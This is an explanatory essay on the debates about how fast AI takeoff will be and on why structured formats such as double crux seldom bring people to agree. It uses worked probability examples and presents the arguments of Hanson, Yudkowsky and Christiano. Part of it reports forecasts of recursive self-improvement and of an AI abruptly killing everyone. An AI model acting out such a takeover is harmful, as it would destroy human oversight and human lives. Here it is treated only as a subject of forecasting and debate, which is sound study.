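# Structured dialogues and double crux on AI takeoff: how they are run, why they seldom change minds, and what works better

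## What AI takeoff is and how people have argued about it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who worry about advanced AI care how long it lasts because a longer takeoff gives them more warning and more chances to notice and fix mistakes. Some expect a jump within days or weeks, while the world still looks normal. Others expect a climb over several years, with the economy in upheaval well before the strongest systems arrive. Since 2008 the two camps have argued in blog debates, published chat logs, joint studies and bets. Most of these exchanges made the disagreement clearer but changed the participants' views little.

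### Fast and slow

In a fast (or hard) takeoff, little of AI's economic effect shows before the most capable AI appears. In a slow (or soft) one, less capable AI has already changed the economy greatly by then. People define the boundary between the two differently. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the durations that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence*: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, which is closer to normal, doubling takes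 about 23 years.

A takeoff can count as slow by this test and still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, total output grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet growth in the second year is only 7%, which some national economies have reached without AI. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff counts as fast.

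Tom Davidson modelled takeoff from trends in computing power and reached a similar conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI in his model goes from doing 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to 100% in about three years, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. The review calls "slow" a poor name for this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects both the slow view and Christiano's description of the fast one. Christiano wrote in his essay that believers in fast takeoff expect annual growth to jump from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In the chat log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered that he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, so no one would ever record 3,000% growth. One of his reasons is that regulation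 and slow adoption limit AI's economic effect. He argued that developers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. Another is that a system with 95% of the final technology may have less than a tenth of its effect, just as chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have no industry. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

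Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result of this loop an intelligence explosion, nicknamed "foom" in the debates below. Christiano expects the loop too. He pictures AI first doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky thinks the loop has a threshold, as a nuclear pile does. If each improvement leads on average to 0.999 further improvements, one improvement sets off about a thousand in all and the chain dies out. At 1.001 the chain has no limit. A very small change in the AI could then determine whether self-improvement barely matters or takes over, with no long middle period that would show up in the economy.

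### Credence, odds and bits

Measuring how far apart two people are, or whether a debate moved them, requires numbers. A credence is the probability a person gives a claim. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, p to 1 − p, so a credence of 80% is odds of 4:1 and 25% is 1:3. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so 50% is 0 bits, 80% is 2 bits and 25% is about −1.6 bits.

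Bits are convenient because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their bits add. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an example. You tell a careful reasoner that you think there is an 80% chance a fair coin came up heads. The reasoner takes your evidence fully into account, adds some independent evidence, and answers 25%. That other evidence must have favoured tails by 12:1, since 4:1 times 1:12 is 1:3 (in bits, 2 − 3.6 = −1.6). If you trust the reasoner, you should now say 25% as well. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a more general theorem that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot both know that they disagree and go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky told an audience in 2011 that he and his opponent both knew the theorem, and that their continued disagreement was therefore embarrassing.

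### The exchanges in order

- 2008: Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.
- 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate it again, live, before a voting audience.
- From about 2016: double crux, a workshop technique for finding the claim that a disagreement turns on.
- 2021: a series of chatroom conversations between MIRI researchers and others, including Christiano, which MIRI (2021) published nearly unedited.
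- 2023: an adversarial collaboration, meaning a joint study by people who disagree and who settle the questions beforehand.
- 2026: a bet on economic growth.

In their 2008 and 2011 debates, Hanson and Yudkowsky had no procedure for locating their disagreement, so these debates are a useful baseline for the more elaborate formats that followed.

### The 2008 blog debate

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and at the time shared the blog with Yudkowsky. They posted mostly in November and December 2008, and the book that collects their debate runs to 730 pages (Haggstrom 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that few developments in history would compare with it, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without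 warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Kaj Sotala's summary in the book gives Hanson's credence as under 1% and Yudkowsky's as over 10%. The odds at those two bounds, 1:99 and 1:9, differ by a factor of 11, or about 3.5 bits, while the same nine-point difference between 50% and 59% is about half a bit.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its own tools to improve them until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had any chance. The closest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good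 tools need thousands of small insights, more than a small team can supply by itself, so they have to come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued from economic history that world growth had jumped sharply only three times, with the first humans, farming and industry, and that the winners' advantage shrank each time as know-how spread more easily.

Yudkowsky thought the first humans were the right precedent for AI takeoff and that farming and industry were poor ones. The human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, yet humans can do enormously more. So a modest change in design can have a huge effect, at least up to the human level. He saw no reason to think the returns stop there, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and evolution never designed people to do science.

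Hanson then estimated that, on Yudkowsky's claim, one AI's capacity would have to rise by twenty orders of magnitude within roughly a week for it to grow from unimportant to able to take over the world. That is about sixty doublings, or one every three hours or so. Yudkowsky replied that he had instead meant some years of development up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude, enough to reach advanced nanotechnology, and further gains afterwards. A day later he added that his argument would also hold for a takeoff lasting two years. This exchange took place on 10 and 11 December, about a month after the opening post. By then they had written a book's worth of argument before either could state the other's claim in a form both accepted.

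Hanson and Yudkowsky did get close to the crux of their disagreement. Hanson framed it as whether AI improves mainly through architecture, the few most general features of a system's design, or through content, its many small pieces of knowledge and skill. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, developers who copy and trade with one another will advance more or less together. If most of the improvement comes from a handful of architectural insights, one team can pull far ahead. Hanson estimated that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it only a millionfold, which he thought was not nearly enough. Yudkowsky reported spending a day asking himself how much of the AI problem could be reduced to large insights, and why he believed his own answer.

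Hanson and Yudkowsky did not agree on what evidence could settle their dispute. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that a research community had already tried out on other problems, above all economists' models of growth. Yudkowsky objected that this rule excluded his argument in advance, because economists take workers' minds as given and his whole argument concerned what happens when somebody redesigns the mind itself.

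The debate stopped without a conclusion. On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that he, like Hanson, felt "burned" and doubted that they would finish. Two days later Hanson wrote that he had gone back to look for the core of Yudkowsky's argument and found little there. Each man thought the other had misdescribed his views. Hanson had described the outcome Yudkowsky hoped for as "a God to rule us all", and Yudkowsky said this misread the point he had repeated most often. In 2013 Hanson was still correcting a summary by Yudkowsky of Hanson's views.

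### The 2011 live debate

On 29 June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated for ninety minutes at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson argued against it, and the audience voted on paper before and after the debate.

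They returned to architecture and content with better examples. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design can't be very complicated, since some 30,000 genes specify the entire human body, and he guessed that AI researchers were missing about ten deep insights. Hanson compared a mind to New York, whose strength lies in the countless things already in it. Few people would move to a new city in the desert, even if it had a much better layout. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. In response to a questioner, they agreed that the less time AI takes to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, other speeds being equal, the more likely it is that one project gets far ahead. In closing, Hanson said that Yudkowsky's scenario was possible but not very likely, and that he was glad someone was working on it. Yudkowsky said that the first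 prototype of a working general intelligence would already have a large advantage, and that he saw no sign of intelligence being divided into many small pieces.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards it was 32 for and 33 against. Hanson won in the sense that he lost fewer votes, seven to Yudkowsky's thirteen. The moderator called the count highly unscientific, and it gives only totals, so nobody can tell how many listeners changed sides. The clearest effect was that twenty fewer people took a side. Hanson made little of the result because, he said, contrarians usually win such votes. He had done even better against the economist Bryan Caplan, where a vote of 42–10 against him became 25–20. A listener in the thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested instead that Hanson did better because he usually restated his opponent's last argument fairly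 before answering it, and Yudkowsky did not. The listener admitted leaning Hanson's way from the start, so this is weak evidence, though the habit takes a speaker little effort.

### What became of the disagreement

In 2016, a contributor to the economics site Econlib still thought Hanson had won the debate. Yudkowsky more or less agreed about the effect on readers and was bitter about it. When he read Christiano's essay in 2021, he felt he was reading Hanson's side of the old debate again, and he wrote that even much longer essays had not let him break people out of "the hypnosis of nodding along with Hansonian arguments". He thought events had refuted Hanson, because the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 had all come as sharp jumps. He guessed that when events contradict the view that progress is smooth, perhaps a third of its believers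 notice, and then they go back to it.

This is one participant's impression, and nobody had measured readers' credences before and after. Both men counted AI progress from 2015 to 2020 as evidence for their own side. In the same log, Christiano judged that whatever predictions one could draw from Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right over that period.

In December 2026 Christiano's test was still unresolved, since world output had not doubled within any recent four-year period, let alone within one year. Ordinary growth so far does little to show which view is right, because Yudkowsky expects such growth right up to the end, and in the threefold-a-year model above, growth stays under 10% until two years before the one-year doubling begins.

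## Decide what the exercise should achieve and how to measure it

Whether the Hanson-Yudkowsky debates failed depends on what they were meant to achieve. An organiser may want convergence (a smaller gap between the participants' credences), mutual understanding, a test that both sides accept, or some benefit to readers. Each aim needs its own measurement, and some measurements have to be taken before the debate starts, which nobody did in 2008.

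### Four aims and their measures

Organizers can measure convergence by asking each participant for a credence on the same claim before and after the exercise, then comparing the gaps. Numbers are better than phrases because people can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center for Applied Rationality's workshop handbook, retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all approved the phrase "serious possibility" for a report but meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. Collecting the numbers privately is better, since having to announce a change of mind to an audience gives a debater a reason not to change it. Recording the gap in bits as well as percentage points is useful because a difference of a few points matters far more near 0% than near 50%.

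The usual measure of mutual understanding is the ideological Turing test, in which a person states the other side's view and people who hold that view judge whether one of their own could have written it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Ideological Turing test*. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, ran it as an experiment with 1,200 people in the UK, 200 from each side of three disputes. They measured how accurately people represent their opponents' arguments because self-reports of open-mindedness may be unreliable.

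Ordinary partisans seem to pass an ideological Turing test quite easily. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers randomly assigned members of both US parties to write 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans, so some had to pretend. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and earned up to $4 for telling real ones from fakes. Both parties imitated each other convincingly, so a short statement judged by strangers is probably too easy a test for people who have argued about takeoff for years. A harder test is to write the opponent's case on the exact point in dispute and have the opponent mark it. Christiano's 2018 description of the fast view would have failed this test, because Yudkowsky rejected its central claim about growth rates.

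People can also understand an opponent and still dislike them, so an organiser who cares about hostility has to measure it separately. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) tested the exercise as a way to reduce hostility. Its 203 participants defended their own side or the opposite one, either in a debate or in writing.

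An agreed test is a question whose answer both sides accept as bearing on the dispute. Sabien considers a double crux successful when the two sides reach this kind of agreement, and treats resolving the whole argument as a bonus. In one of his examples, two people who disagree about school uniforms both accept that schools should have them if they prevent bullying and should not if they don't. A facilitator can measure success by counting the questions for which both parties have signed the same wording, the same source for the answer and a date, then asking each person what credence they would have in the main claim after each possible answer. If someone gives the same number for every answer, they have accepted the question but its answer would not change their view. Christiano's doubling test is precise, but continued ordinary growth would not count against Yudkowsky's view, because he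 expects it.

Psychologists have a format built around this aim, called adversarial collaboration. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) brought together opponents in a political psychology dispute to work on two preregistered studies, with plans fixed in advance. Such a project can succeed even if no one changes their mind.

Readers are the hardest group to measure. The 2011 vote at Jane Street shows why, because its totals don't reveal how many people changed sides. They fit thirteen supporters and seven opponents becoming undecided while nobody crossed over, but they also fit 33 supporters switching to opposing, 32 opponents switching to supporting, and the other twenty becoming undecided. The organiser needs each reader's answer before and after, and ideally a comparison group that spent the same hour on an ordinary article about takeoff. Asking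 readers what each side would predict about some new event also helps, because a reader can learn a great deal about a dispute without changing their credence. A persuasive debater can also move readers towards a false claim, so a change in credence alone doesn't show a benefit.

### What Aumann proved

Aumann's theorem, which Sabien lists among the ideas behind double crux, can make convergence look like the natural aim. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must have the same credence in a claim if three conditions hold. They have a common prior, so they would have the same credences if they had the same information. They are rational, so they update by the rules of probability. And their current credences, called posteriors, are common knowledge, meaning each knows both credences, knows that the other knows both, and so on without end.

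For example, Ann and Bob want to know whether a fair die shows a 3 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6), and Bob learns only whether it is at most 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The die shows 1, so Ann's credence is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2.

1. Ann says 1/3. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/3 for a high number too.
2. Bob says 1/2. Ann now knows that the number is at most 4. If she had seen "high", she would know that it was a 4 and would jump to 100%.
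3. Ann says 1/3 again. Bob concludes that she saw "low", and his credence falls to 1/3 as well.

They agree without ever discussing their evidence, and it was Ann's refusal to budge that moved Bob.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the general proof. Take the set of all situations in which Ann's credence *a* and Bob's credence *b* would be common knowledge. Ann's credence is *a* whatever she has learned within that set, so if she knew only that the truth lay somewhere in the set, her credence would be the average of her possible credences, which is also *a*. By the same reasoning, Bob's would be *b*. But if both knew only this, they would have the same information, and because they share a prior, they would have the same credence, so *a* = *b*.

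Lack of time is a poor excuse for failing to agree. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Cowen and Hanson, citing an earlier version of the result, put the chance that the two still differ by more than ten points after about a thousand bits at under 10%. A page of English carries roughly that much information, and the 2008 debate filled a long book. But the two people have to exchange the right information. It is enough for them to keep telling each other their updated estimates, which debaters seldom do.

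Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ann and Bob end up agreeing on a probability of 1/3 for a claim that is false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when two people's agreed estimate is approximately correct.

### Are lasting disagreements dishonest?

Real people don't behave like Ann and Bob. Cowen and Hanson note that our disagreements are predictable. If John says a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary can usually predict that John's next guess will be above three. If both were rational and had a common prior, her best forecast would be her own estimate, three.

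Cowen and Hanson's explanation is that most people have self-favouring priors, meaning they believe, before seeing any evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Such priors can produce endless disputes when combined with random influences on each person's opinions, such as mood or how they first heard of a topic. Yet people regularly criticise self-favouring beliefs in others. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from disputants breaking standards they hold everyone else to. By this definition, a dishonest disputant need not be lying, and most are deceiving themselves.

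Cowen and Hanson also roughly estimate how rare the exceptions must be. If one person in ten thousand, out of two billion, sought the truth and accepted the theorem, and everyone had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have found each other and stopped disagreeing, except on matters such as values. They know of no such pairs, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships. Yudkowsky is among the people they thank for comments, and he and Hanson later had one of the best-documented lasting disagreements.

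I find the theorem more secure than the diagnosis of self-favouring priors. Cowen and Hanson call that diagnosis a working hypothesis and base it on general observations about how people argue.

 In particular, they concede that the theorem fails once people have different priors, and many of their critics think people do.

### Replies that reject the common prior

Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that each person has their own preferences but not their own probabilities. He also argued that because apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, the common prior, which rules this out under Aumann's theorem, must leave out something important about the world. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian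 View*, objected that on one reading of the model, people never went through an earlier stage where they had priors but no information, so the assumption has no meaning.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, answered by asking where priors come from. If Mary thinks chance could just as easily have given her John's prior and John hers, she has no reason to think her own is the better guide. Hanson proved that rational people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that a flawed origin obliges anyone to abandon a prior, because every chain of justification has to stop somewhere and none is entirely free of bias.

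Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* keeps the common prior but weakens the other conditions of Aumann's theorem one at a time. Those conditions require it to be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update correctly, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that both update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior, reason perfectly, have common knowledge of each other's credences and still disagree. Real debaters seem to be in a similar position. Hanson, who saw little in the core of Yudkowsky's argument, can hardly have been certain that Yudkowsky was updating correctly.

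Small doubts of this kind can cause only limited disagreement. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) proved that when two people share a prior but have only approximate common knowledge of their credences, the gap between those credences is bounded, and the bound depends on how good the approximation is. For one person to be at 10% and the other at 80%, they would need large doubts or different priors.

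Different priors can't justify every disagreement either. Cowen and Hanson point out that in the standard models everyone knows everyone else's prior, so each person knows what the other would conclude from the same information. People who disagree only because of their priors should therefore never surprise each other. Hanson and Yudkowsky did surprise each other over how large a jump Yudkowsky was predicting, so at least part of their disagreement was misunderstanding.

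A lasting disagreement is good evidence that at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed, but only weak evidence that somebody has reasoned badly, and almost no evidence of who. The case for error is stronger when each side regards the other as equally informed and capable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two siblings who remember the family piano in different rooms, where neither has reason to trust their own memory more. Takeoff is further from that case because the debaters disagree about which precedents count, and differing priors are most plausible on questions of this kind.

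### Nobody can expect to move in a particular direction

People who judge a debate often say that the participants should have moved towards each other. That needs an argument, because a rational person can't expect beforehand to move either way. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this in two lines. For a claim H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

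The right-hand side is the average of the credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely you think each is, and it equals the credence you have now. If you expected your credence to rise on average, it should already be higher. In the die example, before Ann spoke the second time, Bob thought there was a 3/4 chance that his credence would fall to 1/3 and a 1/4 chance that it would rise to 100%, so the average was the 1/2 he started with.

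You can check whether people change their minds too much or too little without knowing the right answer. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational person, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Someone who goes from 80% to 60% and back has moved by 0.08 without becoming more certain, which suggests they change their mind too much if it happens often. In a dataset of more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasters moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single record of very small movements can never prove irrationality, so a debater who hardly moved in one exchange may have reasoned well.

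### Shared evidence does not close a gap

Suppose Carla thinks a slow takeoff is 80% likely and Dev thinks it is 10% likely. Both think a certain observation has a 90% chance of occurring if the takeoff will be slow and a 45% chance if it will be fast. The observation's likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so seeing it would double each person's odds of a slow takeoff.

| | Carla | Dev | Gap in points | Gap in bits |
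|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 70 | 5.2 |
| They see it | 88.9% | 18.2% | 70.7 | 5.2 |
| They don't see it | 42.1% | 2.0% | 40.1 | 5.2 |

If they see it, Carla's odds go from 4:1 to 8:1 and Dev's from 1:9 to 2:9. Both move in the same direction, but the gap in percentage points grows slightly. If they don't see it, the gap in percentage points shrinks a lot, but Carla's odds are still 36 times Dev's, as they were at the start. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same number, so it can never change the gap in bits. Enough of it can make the gap unimportant in practice, though the takeoff debate has had nothing that decisive. After ten independent observations like this one, Carla would be at 99.98% and Dev at 99.1%.

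Carla and Dev would still both predict convergence. Carla thinks the observation is 81% likely, so on average she expects Dev to rise from 10% to about 15%. Dev thinks it is 49.5% likely, so on average he expects Carla to fall from 80% to about 65%. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved a general version of this in *Information Validates the Prior*. Under fairly common conditions, each person expects better information to bring the other closer to their own current view. Two debaters can therefore each expect the other to come round, and both be disappointed, without either having made a mistake.

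The gap in bits can narrow only if the two sides update by different amounts. This can happen when one of them learns something the other already knew, or notices an error in their own reasoning. It can also happen when they give the same observation different weight, but that can widen the gap as easily as narrow it. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky both counted the AI progress of 2015 to 2020 in their own favour. In an ideal double crux, the two people expect different answers to some question but would draw the same conclusion from whichever answer came, so their unequal updates narrow the gap. An organiser who wants convergence should look for questions like that, and for facts that only one side knows, before adding to the evidence that both sides already accept.

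## Find the cruxes: the double-crux procedure and its limits

The double-crux procedure is a way to find questions whose answers would bring two people's credences together. A claim is a crux for one of your beliefs if changing your mind about the claim would change your mind about the belief. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

### Origins and preconditions

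The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, had double crux in its curriculum by October 2015. Sabien, then an instructor there, wrote the first full public explanation, which he later reworked into the handbook chapter. He compared the technique to a folk recipe because staff were still trying out different versions. Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, kept changing it, so its advocates don't all describe quite the same thing.

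Sabien's essay sets four preconditions. Each party must be able to think they may be the one who is wrong. Each must assume good faith, which for Sabien means accepting that the other person came to their view for reasons, and that you would hold much the same view after the same experiences. Both must believe that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice. And both must be curious, if not about the truth then at least about how the other person sees things. People who argue about takeoff readily believe there is a true answer. Good faith is harder to keep up over a long dispute, and by December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other had misdescribed his views.

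Sabien also distinguishes a strong version, in which both people know the procedure and have agreed to follow it, from a weak one, in which only one does. In the weak version, a request to talk about underlying reasons can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. He advises going first by explaining what would change your own mind and admitting where you are unsure.

Many other skills help, and their number may explain why the technique had hardly spread beyond CFAR's own circle. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, an essay by Raemon on the reasoning forum LessWrong, lists many of them, including noticing that you have become defensive, letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and keeping track of small pieces of evidence that point the same way. Even people with all these skills can run out of time, since a deep disagreement can take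 years to work through.

### The steps

1. **Find a disagreement.** The two people may hold opposite beliefs, or one may be 60% sure of something and the other 90%.
2. **Operationalise it.** They define their terms and replace the general question with a specific one that an observation could answer. Sabien's example is to stop discussing whether you should be more outgoing and ask whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday. Sometimes the disagreement vanishes at this point, which he counts as a success.
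3. **Look for double cruxes.** Each person writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. They can also search together, with each saying what it would take to make them stop believing their claim.
4. **Check that the crux rings true.** CFAR calls this step "resonate". Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about the crux and notices whether they really would change their mind about the main question.
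5. **Repeat.** If the crux is too vague or too hard to check, they treat it as the new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it.

Sabien admitted that CFAR's teaching was weakest on the search for cruxes, because instructors couldn't fully explain how people find them. If the question "why do you believe that?" gets no useful answer, he suggested asking what the person expects to happen if they are right. He also recommended writing each claim on paper or a whiteboard so that its wording doesn't change. If one person has clear cruxes and the other is struggling to find any, he advised working on the clear ones. With three people, he said, whoever is talking least can listen for misunderstandings between the other two and translate.

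Tyre's shorter version relies on a facilitator, who keeps asking whether some claim would change a person's mind. A draft of *The Basic Double Crux Pattern* uses the example of a dispute about whether people should drink tea. A character called Alex agrees that people shouldn't drink it if it causes cancer, and the facilitator says they have found a double crux. Tyre adds that real conversations often go less smoothly.

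### The ideal case in numbers

Take two invented people, Ines and Rolf, who disagree about H, the claim that the takeoff will be fast. They have found a candidate crux, C. Both think H is 80% likely if C is true and 10% likely if C is false. Ines thinks C is 90% likely and Rolf thinks it is 10% likely. Their credences in H are then

Ines: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Rolf: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

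The gap is 56 points, or 3.7 bits, and all of it comes from their disagreement about C. Learning whether C is true would close the gap, because both would move to 80% if it is and to 10% if it isn't.

Carla and Dev could never narrow their gap in bits, because each observation multiplied both people's odds by the same number. Learning that C is true, by contrast, multiplies Ines's odds on H by about 1.5, because she expected it, and Rolf's by about 20, because he had almost ruled it out. As with Carla and Dev, each expects the other to move toward their own view. Ines expects Rolf to end up, on average, at 73%, exactly where she is now.

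All this depends on settling C. Suppose they instead find evidence that is three times as likely if C is true as if it is false. Ines's credence in C rises from 90% to 96% and Rolf's from 10% to 25%. Their credences in H become 77.5% and 27.5%, so 50 of the 56 points between them remain. Even evidence a hundred times as likely if C is true would leave them almost 6 points apart. A double crux is therefore worth finding only if it is much easier to settle than the question they started with.

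### Where a takeoff session stalls

Ines and Rolf now sit down with a facilitator to look for an equally good crux. Their disagreement is easy to state, so they begin by operationalising it. Rolf suggests Christiano's doubling test. Ines objects because she thinks, like Yudkowsky, that growth might stay normal until very late, so a fast takeoff might never produce a one-year doubling. After some argument they agree to reword H: when an AI first outperforms human experts at nearly all intellectual work, world output will not yet have doubled over any four-year period. They also name a panel to judge what counts as "nearly all". The facilitator asks for their credences again, since people often answer a new wording differently, but Ines still says 73% and Rolf 17%.

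Then each of them lists their cruxes alone. Ines writes that AI can improve its own algorithms quickly, that one team can get far ahead of the rest, and that regulation will delay AI's economic effects. Rolf writes that research depends on experiments, that experiments need chips, and that companies will sell each new model as soon as it is useful. Both lists bear on whether algorithms can improve quickly without more chips, so the facilitator writes a candidate crux on the whiteboard: AI can make AI research ten times faster while the computing power used for that research less than doubles.

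The claim looks like a good crux. If it is true, AI could advance rapidly inside a single company's data centres before it affects much of the economy. If it is false, a takeoff has to wait for new chip factories and power stations, and building those very quickly would itself show up in world output. Ines gives the claim 90% because she expects AI to find better algorithms largely by thinking. Rolf gives it 10% because he expects most ideas to fail until somebody tests them in large, expensive experiments.

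A hurried facilitator might report a double crux at this point, but this one has Rolf and Ines check the claim first. Rolf imagines learning that the claim is true and finds he would raise his estimate only to 35%, because he thinks companies would still sell each improved model along the way, and the economy would change as they did. Ines imagines learning that it is false and finds she would lower hers only to 50%, because she thinks regulation and slow adoption could hide AI's effects even if the takeoff had to wait for chips.

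| | Ines | Rolf | Gap in points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 73% | 17% | 56 | 3.7 |
| The claim is true | 76% | 35% | 41 | 2.6 |
| The claim is false | 50% | 15% | 35 | 2.5 |

The claim matters to both of them, but settling it would close only about a third of the gap between them, measured in bits. Whatever credence in it they agreed on, they would still be 35 to 41 points apart on H. The rest of their disagreement is about how quickly the economy takes up new AI, so they need at least one more crux.

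They can't settle this claim today either, so they repeat the procedure, this time looking for the cruxes of the claim itself. Ines proposes looking at how much of AI's past progress came from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Rolf replies that people found those algorithms by running experiments on a growing stock of chips, so they couldn't infer from the figure what happens when the stock stops growing. They look for a case in which a laboratory's algorithms kept improving while its computing power stayed flat. Rolf says he would count such a case as weak evidence, because the laboratory could have borrowed ideas from others with more chips. Ines would count it as strong. They now agree on what to look for and which view it would support, but not on how strongly it would support it.

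When the facilitator asks why, Rolf says that he trusts long trends across many technologies more than any story about how a new machine will work. Ines says that trends are a poor guide when the thing doing the research changes. They are now discussing how to weigh evidence in general, which nobody in the room can look up. In *Musings on Double Crux*, Raemon describes this as a common failure, in which a debate about a concrete matter turns into one about basic epistemology, and suspects that the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky is a case of it. One commenter on the post had twice tried double crux on a practical issue and both times ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, even though both parties were utilitarians. Another thought that reaching such a point was a success, because the two people then know what they disagree about and can stop arguing about everything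 else. That is fair if the aim is mutual understanding, but if the aim is agreement, Ines and Rolf have spent an afternoon on a harder question than the one they came with.

### Lewis's objections

In October 2017 Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, published the most detailed critique of the technique. He first argued that reasonable people rarely have cruxes on hard questions. They usually arrive at a credence by weighing many considerations on both sides, so losing even the most important one may not change their mind. A sceptic might think the argument from evil is the best reason to doubt that God exists, see it refuted, and still doubt. If cruxes are rare for one person, a claim that is a crux for both people in a disagreement should be much rarer.

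Even when a crux exists, it may be a crux for only one side. Lewis gave the example of his bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher who viewed MIRI more favourably than he did, about whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected losing to change his mind substantially, but he saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman, who could lose and still think well of MIRI on other grounds.

People may also agree that a consideration favours a claim but disagree about how strongly. Suppose two people both start at 30% and accept the same observation as evidence for H. One thinks the observation is eight times as likely if H is true, and the other thinks it is one and a half times as likely. They end up at 77% and 39%. They have no fact to look up, because they already agree on what happened and that it favours H. Ines and Rolf got stuck in a similar way over the laboratory with flat computing power.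 The procedure does allow for different levels of confidence, starting with Sabien's first step. Lewis thought this makes a crux hard to pin down. If any change in credence counts as changing your mind, then everything that supports a belief is a crux for it.

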